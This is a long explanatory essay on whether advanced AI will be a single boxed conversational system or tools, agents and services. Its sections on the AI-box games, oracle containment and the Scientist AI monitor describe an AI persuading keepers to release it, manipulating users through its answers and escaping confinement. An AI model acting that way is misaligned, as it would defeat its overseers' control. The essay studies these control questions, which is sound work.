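# Is a single, sealed, conversational AI a realistic picture of how advanced AI is built and used?

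## Where the picture of a sealed, talking AI came from

Writers on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have often pictured a single machine mind inside a computer, whose only link to the world is an exchange of typed messages with a human keeper. The picture goes back at least to the 1980s, long before anyone could build such a machine, and much of the early argument over whether people could control an AI smarter than themselves assumed it. Critics have since objected that engineers will build advanced AI out of many parts, as they build other software, and that it will be used with tools in ordinary offices and laboratories. Others reply that one capable system could do great harm whatever surrounds it.

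The disagreement affects which safeguards people work on. Someone who expects a single sealed AI will put effort into isolating it and finding overseers it can't corrupt, while someone who expects thousands of connected programs will worry more about who gave each program access to what.

### Models, instances and agents

An advanced AI system today is usually built around a *model*, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called *weights*. Its developer produces the weights by training the model on large amounts of data instead of writing them by hand. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has the file can copy it and run many copies of the model. Each running copy is an *instance*. A company may run thousands of instances of one model at once, each on a different customer's task and without access to the others' work.

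A language model by itself takes in text and produces more text. The ordinary software around it, the *scaffold*, supplies everything else. Suppose a programmer wants to fix a bug. The scaffold sends the model the request and a list of available tools, such as a command that opens a file. The model replies with text in a set format that names the command and the file. The scaffold opens the file and adds its contents to the model's next input. The model then proposes a change, and the scaffold applies it and runs the tests. This cycle repeats until the tests pass or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or cost. Engineers call this *tool use*, and a system that works towards a goal this way over many steps is an *agent*.

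"The AI" can mean the file of weights, one running instance, or an instance with its scaffold and tools. People who argued about the box in the 1990s and 2000s seldom had to choose between these meanings, because they took the AI to be whatever was inside the computer.

### Three claims in one picture

The picture combines three claims. The first is that a single system has all the relevant abilities and acts as a unit (a *monolithic* AI). The second is that this system has contact with the world only through one narrow channel (a *boxed* AI). The third is that people interact with it through conversation.

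Each claim can hold without the others. A chess program on a computer with no network connection is monolithic and boxed, but nobody converses with it. A customer-service chatbot appears to be one speaker, though a dozen separate programs may look up the order, check the refund rules and draft the reply. A single model with a web browser and an email account can chat with people, but it isn't boxed in any useful sense. The control software of a power station may consist of many programs on a private network, so it is boxed but neither monolithic nor conversational.

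People conflate these claims. In this literature, an *oracle* is an AI that only answers questions, whether or not it is sealed. But according to *Oracle*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, people often assume that oracles are boxed, meaning sealed, and sometimes treat the study of oracles as the study of boxed oracles. Conflating the claims matters because evidence against one can look like evidence against the whole picture. If every AI company connected its models to the internet, that would settle whether they are isolated, but not whether general ability resides in one model or in many.

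### The argument before the experiment

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, credited the idea of a sealed AI to the nanotechnology engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler had argued that people could confine superhuman machines physically or by rules, examine their output and use it safely. Vinge thought confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being shut in a house with only limited data access to masters who think a million times more slowly. Each minute the masters spent on a reply would give the prisoner nearly two years to think. Vinge argued that, over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

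The argument assumes an AI confined to a box with a channel for messages. The AI has to be faster than its keepers but not wiser, and the keepers have to act on some of its advice. Keepers who acted on none of it would be safe, but they would have no reason to own the AI.

### The AI-box experiment

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tried the persuasion half of this argument on real people. *AI-Box Experiments* (2002), his message to the SL4 mailing list, where enthusiasts discussed superhuman intelligence, recounts the exchange that prompted him. One person proposes keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its original programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other answers that this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, one well above human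 level, would persuade its keepers to release it. The first person cannot imagine any words that would work, and says it is always possible to say no.

The two then agree to a trial, a private text chat of at least two hours in which one plays the AI and the other the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper may resolve in advance never to open the box. If he keeps it closed, the AI player pays him.

Yudkowsky played the AI in both games he announced in 2002. Nathan Russell was the gatekeeper in March, for a stake of $10, and David McFadzean in July, for $20. Both let him out. Yudkowsky described three later games in a 2008 essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*. People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could convince them to let him out. They seemed to him more curious than sincerely certain that no AI could persuade them, but the money tempted him, and he played after checking that they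 could afford to lose it. He won the first game and lost the next two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Three wins in five is a striking score for a human whose opponents could type "no" for two hours, but it is very little data. Even if the five gatekeepers had been a random sample, the result would fit any underlying success rate from roughly 15 to 95 percent. The sample was far from random because the gatekeepers had volunteered, and the same man played the AI every time. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

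Secrecy further weakens the games as evidence. When a list member asked to read the conversations, Yudkowsky refused, saying that readers would conclude that they personally would have held firm. His point about readers is fair, but the refusal means that nobody outside the games can tell whether he won with an argument that a real AI could use, or with something that worked only because both players knew it was a game. The most he has disclosed, in *Shut up and do the impossible!*, is that he used no special trick or bribe and "just did it the hard way".

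#### What the rules leave out

The first two games had few rules beyond secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky later wrote a protocol for others to follow, and its rules show what he meant to test. The AI player may promise the gatekeeper anything within the fiction but may not offer him anything of real value outside it. The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad logic, flat refusal and dropping out of character, as long as he keeps talking until time is up. He must release the AI voluntarily, so it does not count if the AI player tricks him into typing the words of release or gets him to accept a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape.

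Other rules favour the AI player. In the standard game, a single gatekeeper decides alone, though one variant uses a committee. If the gatekeeper wants to test the AI or inspect its code, the AI player decides the result.

These choices fit the sceptic's claim that no text from any mind, however superior, could change his decision. One good counterexample would refute that claim, and one from a human would be more convincing than one from a superhuman machine. The rule about tests prevents the gatekeeper from inventing the results. Otherwise, a gatekeeper might declare in the first minute that the code was malicious, and the players would learn nothing about persuasion. Yudkowsky told the mailing list that he was not designing a fair game. In role-play both sides should have a chance of winning, but here, finding that the AI player had no chance at all would have been a legitimate answer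 to the question.

The same rules are a poor model of how people develop software. Developers work in teams and can take a week over a decision. They run tests whose results the program being tested cannot dictate, at least when the tests work as intended. They usually grant access piece by piece, to this folder or that website, and can withdraw it, rather than making a single choice between "in" and "out". A LessWrong commenter made part of this point in response to *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, a player's account of a later game. Faced with a real boxed AI, he said, he would tell it that its case sounded plausible, sleep on it and consult some other clever people, none of which the game allows.

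The rules also depart from real development in the other direction, by barring the AI player from winning through a flaw in the box or malicious code hidden in a useful answer. A security engineer would worry about both before worrying about persuasion. The experiment therefore tests only whether a determined talker can persuade a lone person who has resolved not to give in. It does not estimate how often a real AI would escape from a real laboratory.

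### The oracle as a safety proposal

Ten years after Yudkowsky's games, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute made a serious study of boxed AI. Their paper, *Thinking inside the box* (2012), examined "Oracle AI", which they defined as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* attributes the name to Bostrom and calls the oracle a "regularly proposed solution". The three researchers concluded that such a system might be safer than an unrestricted one but would still be dangerous.

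Armstrong made the case more briefly in a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which defines an oracle more narrowly as a confined AI with no physical manipulators that people can reach only through text messages. This matches the popular picture of a sealed, talking machine. Armstrong conceded most of the objection in advance. He cited Yudkowsky's three wins in five AI-box games and expected a real oracle to be far more persuasive, able to exploit rivalries inside an institution or offer its keepers a world without disease. It might also become so useful to the economy that nobody would dare switch it off.

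Armstrong gave three reasons to box an AI even though a box cannot stop it from persuading people. First, the box still closes off many other ways out, since the AI has no access to machinery or factories. Second, a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe free agent. Libertarians, communists and religious believers would each want an autonomous AI to hold different values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle stays in the box and answers accurately. Third, the box can be combined with other precautions.

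Some of those precautions limit how much information passes through the channel. An oracle that may reply only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" gives out at most about 1.6 bits per answer, so it would need many answers to build up a manipulative case. If it may report a probability to three significant figures, the limit rises to around ten bits. Its operators can also reset it after every run, which makes long plans harder to sustain. Armstrong expected restrictions on input to help less, because a superhuman mind could infer a great deal from the wording of the questions alone, and its operators couldn't know how much.

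Other precautions are meant to catch lies. The keepers might put the same question to several oracles of different design that cannot communicate. A lie would then succeed only if they all told the same one. The keepers might instead ask only questions that people could answer given enough time, then exhaustively check a random thousand of the answers, selected after the oracle has given them. If all thousand were sound, the keepers could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of the answers were bad. That limits how often answers are bad, but not how much damage one bad answer might do.

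Armstrong thought most of the gains from further research lay in shaping the oracle's motivations, because people probably already knew how to build good barriers and the checks were too uncertain to rely on. The box's advocates therefore saw it as a supplement to work on the hard problem of motivation.

### Bostrom's four types

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described the oracle as one of four "castes" of advanced AI. *Superintelligence 15*, a summary written for an online reading group that December, lists all four. Some of the everyday examples below are Bostrom's, and others come from people in the reading group.

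| Type | What it does | Modest example |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions and does nothing else | Pocket calculator |
| Genie | Carries out a high-level command, then waits for the next | Industrial robot |
| Sovereign | Acts on its own in the world, possibly towards long-range aims | Automated trading system |
| Tool | Does its job without pursuing goals of its own | Constraint solver |

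Bostrom held that each type could more or less imitate the others, so the types differ in their approach to keeping control rather than in what they can ultimately achieve. He saw little difference between genies and sovereigns, and little point in a genie under heavy physical containment, since its owners might as well ask an oracle for blueprints. He did not think it obvious which type is safest. An oracle obeys whoever asks the questions, and if that is one person, a good deal depends on that person's character.

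An oracle may also be more of an agent than it looks. *Superintelligence 15* reproduces Yudkowsky's old reply to people who think a machine that only answers questions needs no goals. He argued that to find a good answer, the machine has to decide what to think about, what information to seek and which of countless possible replies to choose, and that all of this is goal-directed work even though none of it feels like wanting something. In the discussion of the next chapter, *Superintelligence 16*, one participant understood Bostrom to have raised a similar doubt about tools, that a strong enough search for solutions is more or less a goal. Holden Karnofsky's case for "tool AI" starts from the opposite intuition.

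The reading-group summary sorts the four types along two axes: how far the AI pursues goals and how much say people keep over what it does. Neither axis concerns whether the AI is one program or many. A chat assistant that looks things up is close to an oracle, and a coding agent that takes a task, works on it for an hour and then waits is close to a genie, however many models each contains.

### Did anyone expect AI to arrive in a box?

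In all of this, the box is a recommendation. In the 2002 exchange, the person who wants reassurance proposes it, and Yudkowsky denies that it would work. He did not claim that developers would build one. The day after he announced his results, Colin Hales, another list member, objected that an AI able to argue its way out would never have been in the box. Yudkowsky answered, "I mostly agree". He added that some people would still argue for a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or for training the AI with outside exposure and sealing it afterwards. He said all of this was moot if humans could not keep the AI in.

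In his next message, *RE: AI-Box Experiments* (2002), Hales called the scenario nice as a game but flawed as a real situation, because an AI could not become intelligent in "sensory lockup" and would have to learn by open contact with the world. His claim about learning was too strong. Developers train language models on stored copies of human writing, and a trained model can then run on a machine with no outside connection. Yudkowsky had already allowed for this when he mentioned in passing that an AI could be trained first and sealed later.

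Vinge came closer to making a forecast. Drexler had proposed building rules into the machine's mind as an alternative to walls, and Vinge argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted rival, so human competition would favour the more dangerous version. Armstrong made no forecast. He thought it very hard to predict which approach to AI would succeed, and chose methods that might apply to many designs. He hoped people would push for oracles over general AI, which suggests he did not assume oracles would be built anyway.

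Some people do seem to have predicted a sealed AI. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a web page for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares recall that about fifteen years earlier, sceptics insisted that nobody would be foolish enough to give an advanced AI much freedom, and that any builder would surely keep it in a box with trained and suspicious gatekeepers. They call that idea "rather quaint" now that companies work hard to connect their AIs to the internet. They name none of these sceptics and are recalling their own opponents, so it is hard to judge how common the view was. If their account is right, the people who predicted a sealed AI were mainly those who were less worried about AI. In that case, the connections companies now build are evidence against the old reassurance that AI would be sealed, but they do little to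 answer people who never believed it would be.

These authors were less committed to the idea of one unified mind than the phrase "an AI in a box" suggests. Armstrong thought that copies of AIs with different skills might join into a networked "super-committee", and that this could become what people refer to as "an AI". Vinge listed large computer networks among the routes to superhuman intelligence, and thought a strongly superhuman mind would probably be a society of very competent components.

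## The view that advanced AI will be a tool that reports options

A box is useful only if the AI inside it might otherwise do something its keepers don't want. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought an advanced AI need not want anything. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), he assessed whether people should donate to the institute, where Yudkowsky worked. The institute hoped to make AI "Friendly" by working out its goals so carefully in advance that it could safely act on its own. Karnofsky objected that the institute had overlooked a safer and more familiar kind of program, which he called a *tool*. Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, read a draft and thought the objection was mistaken, but admitted that his colleagues had not yet answered it clearly in writing.

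### Google Maps as the model

A LessWrong member later reposted the argument by itself as *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*. It starts from Google Maps, which compares possible routes, scores each by factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and look at another. The program isn't driven by an aim to maximise anything and has no reason to trick the driver, though its behaviour, like any behaviour, can be described as maximising something. Karnofsky thought practically all software worked like this, including search engines and chess programs. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers on television but could just as easily have displayed its top candidates with a score beside each.

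He explained the difference between a tool and an agent with two sets of instructions. Both first calculate which action would do best by some measure, given a fixed body of data. A tool then shows the user that action, along with its likely effects and some good alternatives, while an agent carries out the action.

Karnofsky argued that in most software, the code that works out an answer is separate from the code that acts on it, so a programmer could make the last step "display" instead of "execute". He also suspected, with less confidence, that intelligence consists of considering actions and scoring them before taking any. If so, the steps could be separated in any intelligent program. He allowed for exceptions, such as an enhanced copy of a human brain whose workings nobody understood. But nobody could install carefully designed goals in such a system either, so the exception did not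 help the institute's case.

Karnofsky therefore distinguished a tool from two kinds of oracle. The institute's discussions of oracles that he had seen pictured a hostile agent held in by force, as in the AI-box experiment. He also knew of a version in which designers give an agent a wish to answer helpfully, which he thought likely to be as hard to build as Friendly AI. A tool, as he described it, would have no wish to escape or to help. It might misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first, but he saw no reason to expect deliberate deception. He concluded that a tool "ought to be our default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

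Karnofsky had already heard several objections. Some people expected AGI to come from a program rewriting its own code, which they thought would inevitably produce an agent. He replied that programmers could stop such a process after a set number of rounds and keep the result as a tool. Others said a tool would need to gather data, which is already a kind of action. He answered that it could work from the data it had and recommend that people collect more, and that its users could gradually relax their checks as they gained experience. A third group expected someone to build an agent anyway in a race for power. He granted this might happen, but thought anyone reckless enough to do it would also ignore the institute's theory of Friendliness, so he saw the remedy as security against reckless people.

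### The tool as a program

Karnofsky had written the tool out as a short program a year earlier, in correspondence with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who valued the institute's work. The program appears in Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), their published emails. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest way to heat a house. The program would run as follows:

1. `construct_utility_function` turns the request into a scoring rule. Here, a lower heating bill earns a higher score.
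2. A loop goes through a fixed list of possible actions one at a time: insulate the roof, replace the boiler, and so on.
3. `prediction_function` estimates what would happen if the user took that action, using a fixed data set larger than any person could process.
4. The scoring rule gives the predicted outcome a number.
5. If the number beats the best so far, the program records the action as the new leader.
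6. At the end of the list, `report` displays the leading action, broken into parts, with predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

No line of the program sends a command to anything outside it. Karnofsky thought only the prediction function had to do something that people and computers could not do at the time. He expected programmers to write that function by discovering how people make predictions and running the same method on better hardware.

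Tallinn thought the danger lay in that prediction function. A program able to predict the whole world would have to contain most of what makes an AGI hard to control, and Karnofsky had represented all of it as a single named function. Tallinn also pointed out that a trivial "master" program could turn the tool into an agent. It would repeatedly query the tool for the best data to send over the internet in pursuit of some goal, then send that data. Karnofsky agreed that this would "probably though not definitely" work. Tallinn added that groups with competing tools would be under pressure to reduce the time each tool spent waiting for a human.

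Karnofsky called a tool AI enormously dangerous because it would help its user get whatever the user wanted. He worried more about a person using it to take over the world than about the program doing so. Karnofsky's scenario required the first AGI to be a tool, to have no side effects and not to help anyone build another kind of AGI. Tallinn put the chance of all three at below ten percent, and probably below one percent.

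### What the program leaves unexplained

Yudkowsky answered for the institute in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He called four parts of the program "magical", meaning that nobody had yet explained how they worked: the understanding of what the user wants, the model of the world behind the predictions, the method of finding good plans without examining every possible one, and the explanation to the user.

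The search for plans is the easiest of the four to overlook, because the program just loops over all possible actions. Even Google Maps doesn't check every route. Yudkowsky compared the problem to Rubik's Cube, where anyone can calculate exactly what a given sequence of turns will do, but finding the shortest solution is extremely hard. Mathematicians and programmers took about thirty years to establish that twenty moves are always enough and sometimes necessary. They had to invent new algorithms and run them on computers, because ordinary human foresight would not have been enough, even if sped up. Unlike a route finder, a planner that could match them would need to do original computer science and write its own code.

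A person may also be unable to check the AI's explanation of an option. If the chess computer Deep Blue recommends a pawn move and its user asks why, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. An AI might likewise propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and no human could confirm by reasoning alone that the protein would fold as predicted. A laboratory could test it, but only by carrying out part of the plan. So a person who approves such plans often takes them on trust.

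The obvious fix is to tell the program to prefer plans that the user will understand, but Yudkowsky used a reader's example to show how this can go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the program answers that he will soon die of it whatever he does. He believes this and kills himself, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost. If the program instead scored answers only by how good the outcome is, it might tell the patient something false because believing it would lead to a better result. In both cases the program chooses its words for their effect on the reader, which Karnofsky had said a tool would have no reason to do.

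Karnofsky replied in the comments that the display need not optimise anything. A fixed routine could print the plan and answer questions about its effects, and people could adjust the program until its plans looked safe. Yudkowsky doubted that a fixed routine could do this, because every plan has countless effects and a useful summary has to pick out those that people care about. He imagined a plan that freed up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music collections. Without information that people value music, the program might not list the loss. Karnofsky pointed out, again using Google Maps as his example, that ordinary developers had often built usable displays for software whose calculations he could not follow. Yudkowsky thought the comparison with a map program was weak evidence about something as complex as a mind.

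They also disagreed about ordinary software. Yudkowsky pointed out that a computer reallocates its memory without asking permission, a car adjusts its fuel mixture without consulting the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that present them with choices because those are the ones they deal with. Whether a program should involve a person depends on whether the person's advice is worth the trouble of asking, and in most code it isn't. This is a good answer to the claim that nearly all software merely advises, but it doesn't show that a program with much wider powers would, or should, be allowed to act without asking.

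### Gwern's two arguments for agents

The independent researcher Gwern took the case against tools further in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016. He argued that agents would be both more commercially competitive and more intelligent than tools.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If one step takes a fraction *h* of total time and cannot be made faster, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times as fast. Suppose an AI needs 90 minutes to prepare a plan and a person needs 10 to review it. If the AI becomes a hundred times faster, the job still takes nearly 11 minutes, more than nine-tenths of it spent on the review. As the AI improves, its owner gains more by removing the person, and might gain even by switching to a worse AI that needs no review.

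Human review of an AI's choices may also lose its value. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as simple as clicking on the wrong square. He added that customers rarely want advice for its own sake. Someone who asks for directions, for example, would rather already be at the destination. Regulation and fear of disaster might slow the move from advice to action, but he expected the pressure for it to continue.

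Gwern's second argument was that choosing actions makes a system better at thinking. A program that can choose which data to study, which part of an image to examine closely or how long to work on a question wastes less effort than one that treats everything alike. In statistics, for example, a medical trial that checks its results as they come in can often stop after a fraction of the patients that a fixed design would need. He also offered a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only report. He noted that this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless.

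Some of these "actions" happen entirely inside the program. A program that chooses where to look in an image, or how long to calculate, can still hand its result to a person and wait, so Karnofsky could accept both choices in a tool. Searching the internet or running an experiment, however, involves acting on the outside world. Karnofsky had allowed for a small set of approved ways to collect data, but the more a developer expands that set to improve the answers, the less the result resembles the program he described. The argument is therefore strongest against tools that need new information to answer well and can get it only by acting.

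Gwern also used Karnofsky's own example, a map program, to argue against him. Millions of drivers follow the routes that such a program recommends, which changes the traffic that the program predicts and can leave everyone worse off. A system that only advises can still have large effects if people habitually follow its advice.

### Barak's forklift

By 2023, language models trained almost entirely to predict the next piece of text could answer questions on almost any subject. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argued in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023) that such a model resembles a forklift. A weak person with a forklift can lift more than a champion weightlifter, though the forklift has no plans of its own. Similarly, a person or an AI agent can use the model's intelligence for purposes that don't come from the model.

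Barak accepted that agents are useful and that companies would build them, but he disagreed with Gwern about where an agent gets its intelligence. He argued that a system that has to act and then wait for a result cannot learn from trillions of examples in a reasonable time, whereas one that predicts stored text can. He estimated that next-word prediction accounted for 99.9 percent of the computation behind an agent built on a model like GPT-4, with a small amount of further training and instructions turning the model into an agent. He thought that if many agents share the same underlying model, a world of many competing agents is more likely than one dominated by a single AI, though he did not claim that such a world would be safer.

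One reader objected that a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent, and that competition encourages people to do it. The objection doesn't contradict Barak's account of the training, but it makes that account less reassuring, because a thin layer is also easy to add. His figure of 99.9 percent is also dated, since developers have since put far more computation into *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success.

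### An economic model of the two futures

Gwern argued that agents would be worth more than tools, but didn't estimate how much more. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the research organisation RAND, estimated the difference with a model of economic growth. In his "Tool World", AI helps human researchers but never replaces a worker. In his "Agent World", AI systems do the work themselves, and their number grows as companies buy more computing power. He ran the model 1,000 times for the years 2025 to 2045, each time with newly drawn values for the uncertain quantities.

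In the table, *H* is the number of human workers and *N* the number of AI agents at work, each worth *w* humans. *R* is the number of human researchers and *M* the number of AI researchers, each worth *q* humans. *t* is the boost a tool gives a human researcher.

| | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|
| Labour producing goods and services | *H* | *H* + *wN* |
| Research effort | (1 + *t*)*R* | *R* + *qM* |
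| Average yearly growth, mean of all runs | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Average yearly growth, median run | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Mean size of the economy in 2045 (Tool World = 1) | 1 | 3.55 |

Without AI, the model economy grows by 1.8 percent a year, so tools add very little. The main reasons are in the first two rows. Sytsma let *t* vary between 0.1 and 0.9, so even the best tool less than doubles what a researcher produces, and the number of researchers depends on the human population. Agents have no such limit. He also assumed that each agent is worth at least one human, that agents can fully substitute for people, and that the problem of making them safe has been solved in Agent World. He called the ranking of the two worlds unsurprising, given how he had defined them. Tools still did slightly better in about 2 percent of runs, when agents were few and inefficient.

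The model therefore can't settle whether tools are inferior, because it assumes most of the answer, but it does estimate the economic incentive to go beyond them. Sytsma calculated that Tool World would need benefits outside the model, such as safety, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 years of current output to make up for the growth it gives up by 2045. He considered that a fairly low bar if the alternative carried a real risk of catastrophe. A single company deciding whether to sell an agent would calculate differently, because it would collect much of the profit and bear only a small part of the risk.

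### Bengio's Scientist AI

The most developed recent version of the tool idea comes from Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting in it. One part would generate theories to account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability that reflects how much the plausible theories disagree.

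Karnofsky had expected software to be a tool unless somebody made it an agent. Bengio and his colleagues instead think engineers must work to build AI that has no goals. Language models train on text written by people, who have goals, so a model that imitates the text can also imitate the pursuit of goals. The system they propose would treat a written statement as evidence about its writer, and would try to explain the statement rather than copy it or assume it is true.

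The 2025 Scientist AI paper also accepts that other people will build agents, and it proposes using the Scientist AI to check their actions. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and the surrounding software would block the action if that probability were too high. This partly avoids Yudkowsky's problem of plans that no human can check, because no human has to understand the plan, but people would still need grounds to trust the estimate. Tallinn's worry also remains, since anyone with access to a good enough predictor could turn it into an agent by running it in a loop. The paper sets out a research programme and describes how such a system might work, but it does not show that one can keep up with the agents it is supposed to guard.

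### How the predictions have fared

*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* (West, 2023) asked who had been right, but the answer was still unclear. One reply judged both sides fairly wrong, because single systems had become much more general than the tool camp expected while remaining "extremely non-agentic". Another reader expected agents by default, and said he would count himself very wrong if, five years later, the leading systems were still basically autocomplete and could not take long series of actions without a person. By late 2026, less than five years later, the strongest models were routinely working as agents on long tasks.

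Karnofsky was right that a very capable general system could first appear as something that answers and then waits, but wrong about how long it would stay that way. In 2011 he wrote that people don't connect software to something that acts until they are very confident it is safe. But a commenter on *AGI isn't just a technology* recalls that someone connected GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, to a computer's command line and tried to make it autonomous within weeks of its release to developers in June 2020. Karnofsky also expected programmers to need a fundamental understanding of general intelligence before they could build it, but they made a lot of progress without that understanding by training large networks on data.

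He had already changed his mind on a related question by the time Gwern's essay appeared. He had once guessed that AI researchers had good reasons for being unworried about the dangers, and he saw the difference between tools and agents as a strong candidate. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he explained that getting to know the researchers better had helped persuade him otherwise.

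Yudkowsky's claim that useful software tends to act without asking has held up well, and so has his expectation that a strong problem-solver would write and run its own programs. His worked examples fit less well, because they assume that designers write down a measure of success for the program to maximise, and nobody writes such a formula into a language model. He also listed understanding what a user wants among the unexplained components, and training on human language has improved this a great deal. The underlying worry still applies in a milder form, because training on people's ratings rewards answers that people like, whether or not they are true.

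Gwern's economic forecast has held up best. His claim about intelligence has held up in one respect, since models answer hard questions better when they can choose how long to work and can look things up or run code. But the broad knowledge that makes those choices useful came largely from predicting stored text, as Barak argued. Gwern later added a note to his essay saying he had been struck by how well GPT-3 could imitate agents after learning only to predict.

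The separation between calculating and acting has survived, but it now lies between the model and its scaffold, not where Karnofsky put it. A language model contains no list of scored actions that a user could inspect. But when it outputs a command, the scaffold can either show the command to a person and wait for approval, as a tool would, or run it at once. Many coding agents let the user choose between the two, so the same model can be used as a tool or as an agent.

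## The view that general ability will come from many services

Karnofsky and his critics argued mostly about whether a single AI program would show people its answers or act on them. Eric Drexler, whom Vinge had credited with the idea of a sealed AI, later questioned whether there would be one such program at all. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) collects documents that he circulated from late 2016, while at the Future of Humanity Institute, and describes an alternative he called Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). He argued that a large and growing collection of AI systems, each doing limited jobs, could together do everything that people expected of an AGI, even if no single system could.

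### Services instead of minds

Drexler looked at AI as an industry in which research and development produces systems that perform tasks for a client, which may be a person or another program. He called this providing a *service*. These systems make it possible to automate more and more human tasks, including those that make up AI research.

A service in Drexler's sense delivers a bounded result using bounded time and resources. Translation was one of his main examples. A translation system takes in a text, returns it in another language and stops. It would translate better if it knew more history, psychology and chemistry, so it might end up with broader knowledge than any person. But if developers train it to translate well with little computation, any computation it uses for other plans is waste, and training will tend to remove it. Drexler concluded that very broad knowledge need not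 lead to strategic behaviour. His conclusion depends on developers rewarding the task they intend, which is easier to arrange for translation than for running a business.

He also separated learning from ability. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. The two go together in humans, but AI developers routinely separate them by training a system, freezing it and releasing copies that work without learning anything further. He used self-driving cars as an example of how such systems could still improve. Thousands of cars send driving data to a central development team, which trains and tests a better version and sends it to every car, so the system improves without any car rewriting its own software.

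Drexler defined general intelligence as an open-ended capacity to develop new abilities. In a collection of services, that capacity is itself a service, one that develops new services. He pictured services as tiles covering the space of all possible tasks. Suppose a planetary scientist wants a program that picks out unusual rocks in photographs of Mars. The system first looks for an existing service that fits. If the closest one handles photographs of deserts on Earth, retraining it may be enough. If nothing is close, the request goes to a service that designs and trains new ones, so the scientist waits longer and pays more. Harder cases go to still broader services, which experiment with new network designs and training methods. Once the rock-finding service exists, the next person who needs it can use it immediately.

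Drexler suggested using a neural network to match tasks to services. The network can turn each task and each service into a long list of numbers, so that similar items get similar lists. The system then picks the service whose list is nearest to the task's. The Chinese retailer Alibaba was already recommending products this way from among billions of items.

One of the services could be a common front end that coordinates the rest, so the result would look like a single assistant and users might never notice the parts. Drexler wrote that the "C" in CAIS meant much the same as the "G" in AGI, so anyone who thought an AGI could do something beyond CAIS had either misunderstood the model or thought it unworkable. This makes part of his claim true by definition, but his account of how people would build general ability, by combining systems with different skills, could turn out false.

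### Faster AI research without a machine that rewrites itself

In 1966 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a machine better than people at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", as each generation designed a more capable successor. Later writers usually imagined a single agent improving itself. Drexler kept the idea of an intelligence explosion but argued that it doesn't require such an agent. He reasoned that if AI can eventually automate any human task, it can eventually automate AI research, which consists of human tasks. Different systems can invent training methods, write tests, search for better network designs and design chips, and none of them has to be able to do everything. Each system can stay fixed while people and other systems use it to build something better.

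The process had already begun in a small way by 2017, when researchers had programs that searched for network designs and learning rules that outperformed existing ones. People still had to define what the programs searched through, and Drexler expected that this work, along with fundamental innovations, would require human insight for some time. He thought partial automation could still speed up research a great deal.

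He also argued that an AI would have to be good at developing AI before it could improve itself to a dangerous level. Its makers would therefore have an excellent development tool before they had a dangerous agent, and they could use the tool to speed up their ordinary work. Packing the whole research process into one opaque, self-modifying program would be harder, and he saw no benefit in it. Developers would still build agents for particular jobs, but these would be products of AI development, and progress would not depend on them. The tool is less certain to come before the dangerous agent if one round of training produces many abilities together, because skill at AI research may then arrive along with abilities the makers did not want.

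Drexler also rejected the forecast of a sealed AI. He expected the capacity for AI research to be spread widely, "beyond any 'box'", and each advanced system to exist alongside others of similar ability.

### Forecast, advice and conceded risks

Drexler said his model was both a forecast and a recommendation. He forecast that companies would automate AI research piece by piece, that very capable services would arrive before very capable general agents, and that the services would leave little practical reason to build the agents. He did not predict how many organisations would lead. Research was spread across many groups when he wrote, but if progress accelerated and depended on private tools, one group might pull far ahead.

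Drexler's forecast also addresses Gwern's argument that competition will push people out of decisions. He agreed that this would happen with fast "tactical" decisions in markets and on battlefields, but he expected leaders to keep strategic decisions for themselves, because the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people have time to evaluate advice.

He advised developers to keep working as they mostly did already. They should build systems from distinct parts with known functions, test them before release, keep development separate from use, and set some systems to compete with or criticise others. He thought developers would readily accept this because it is also good engineering.

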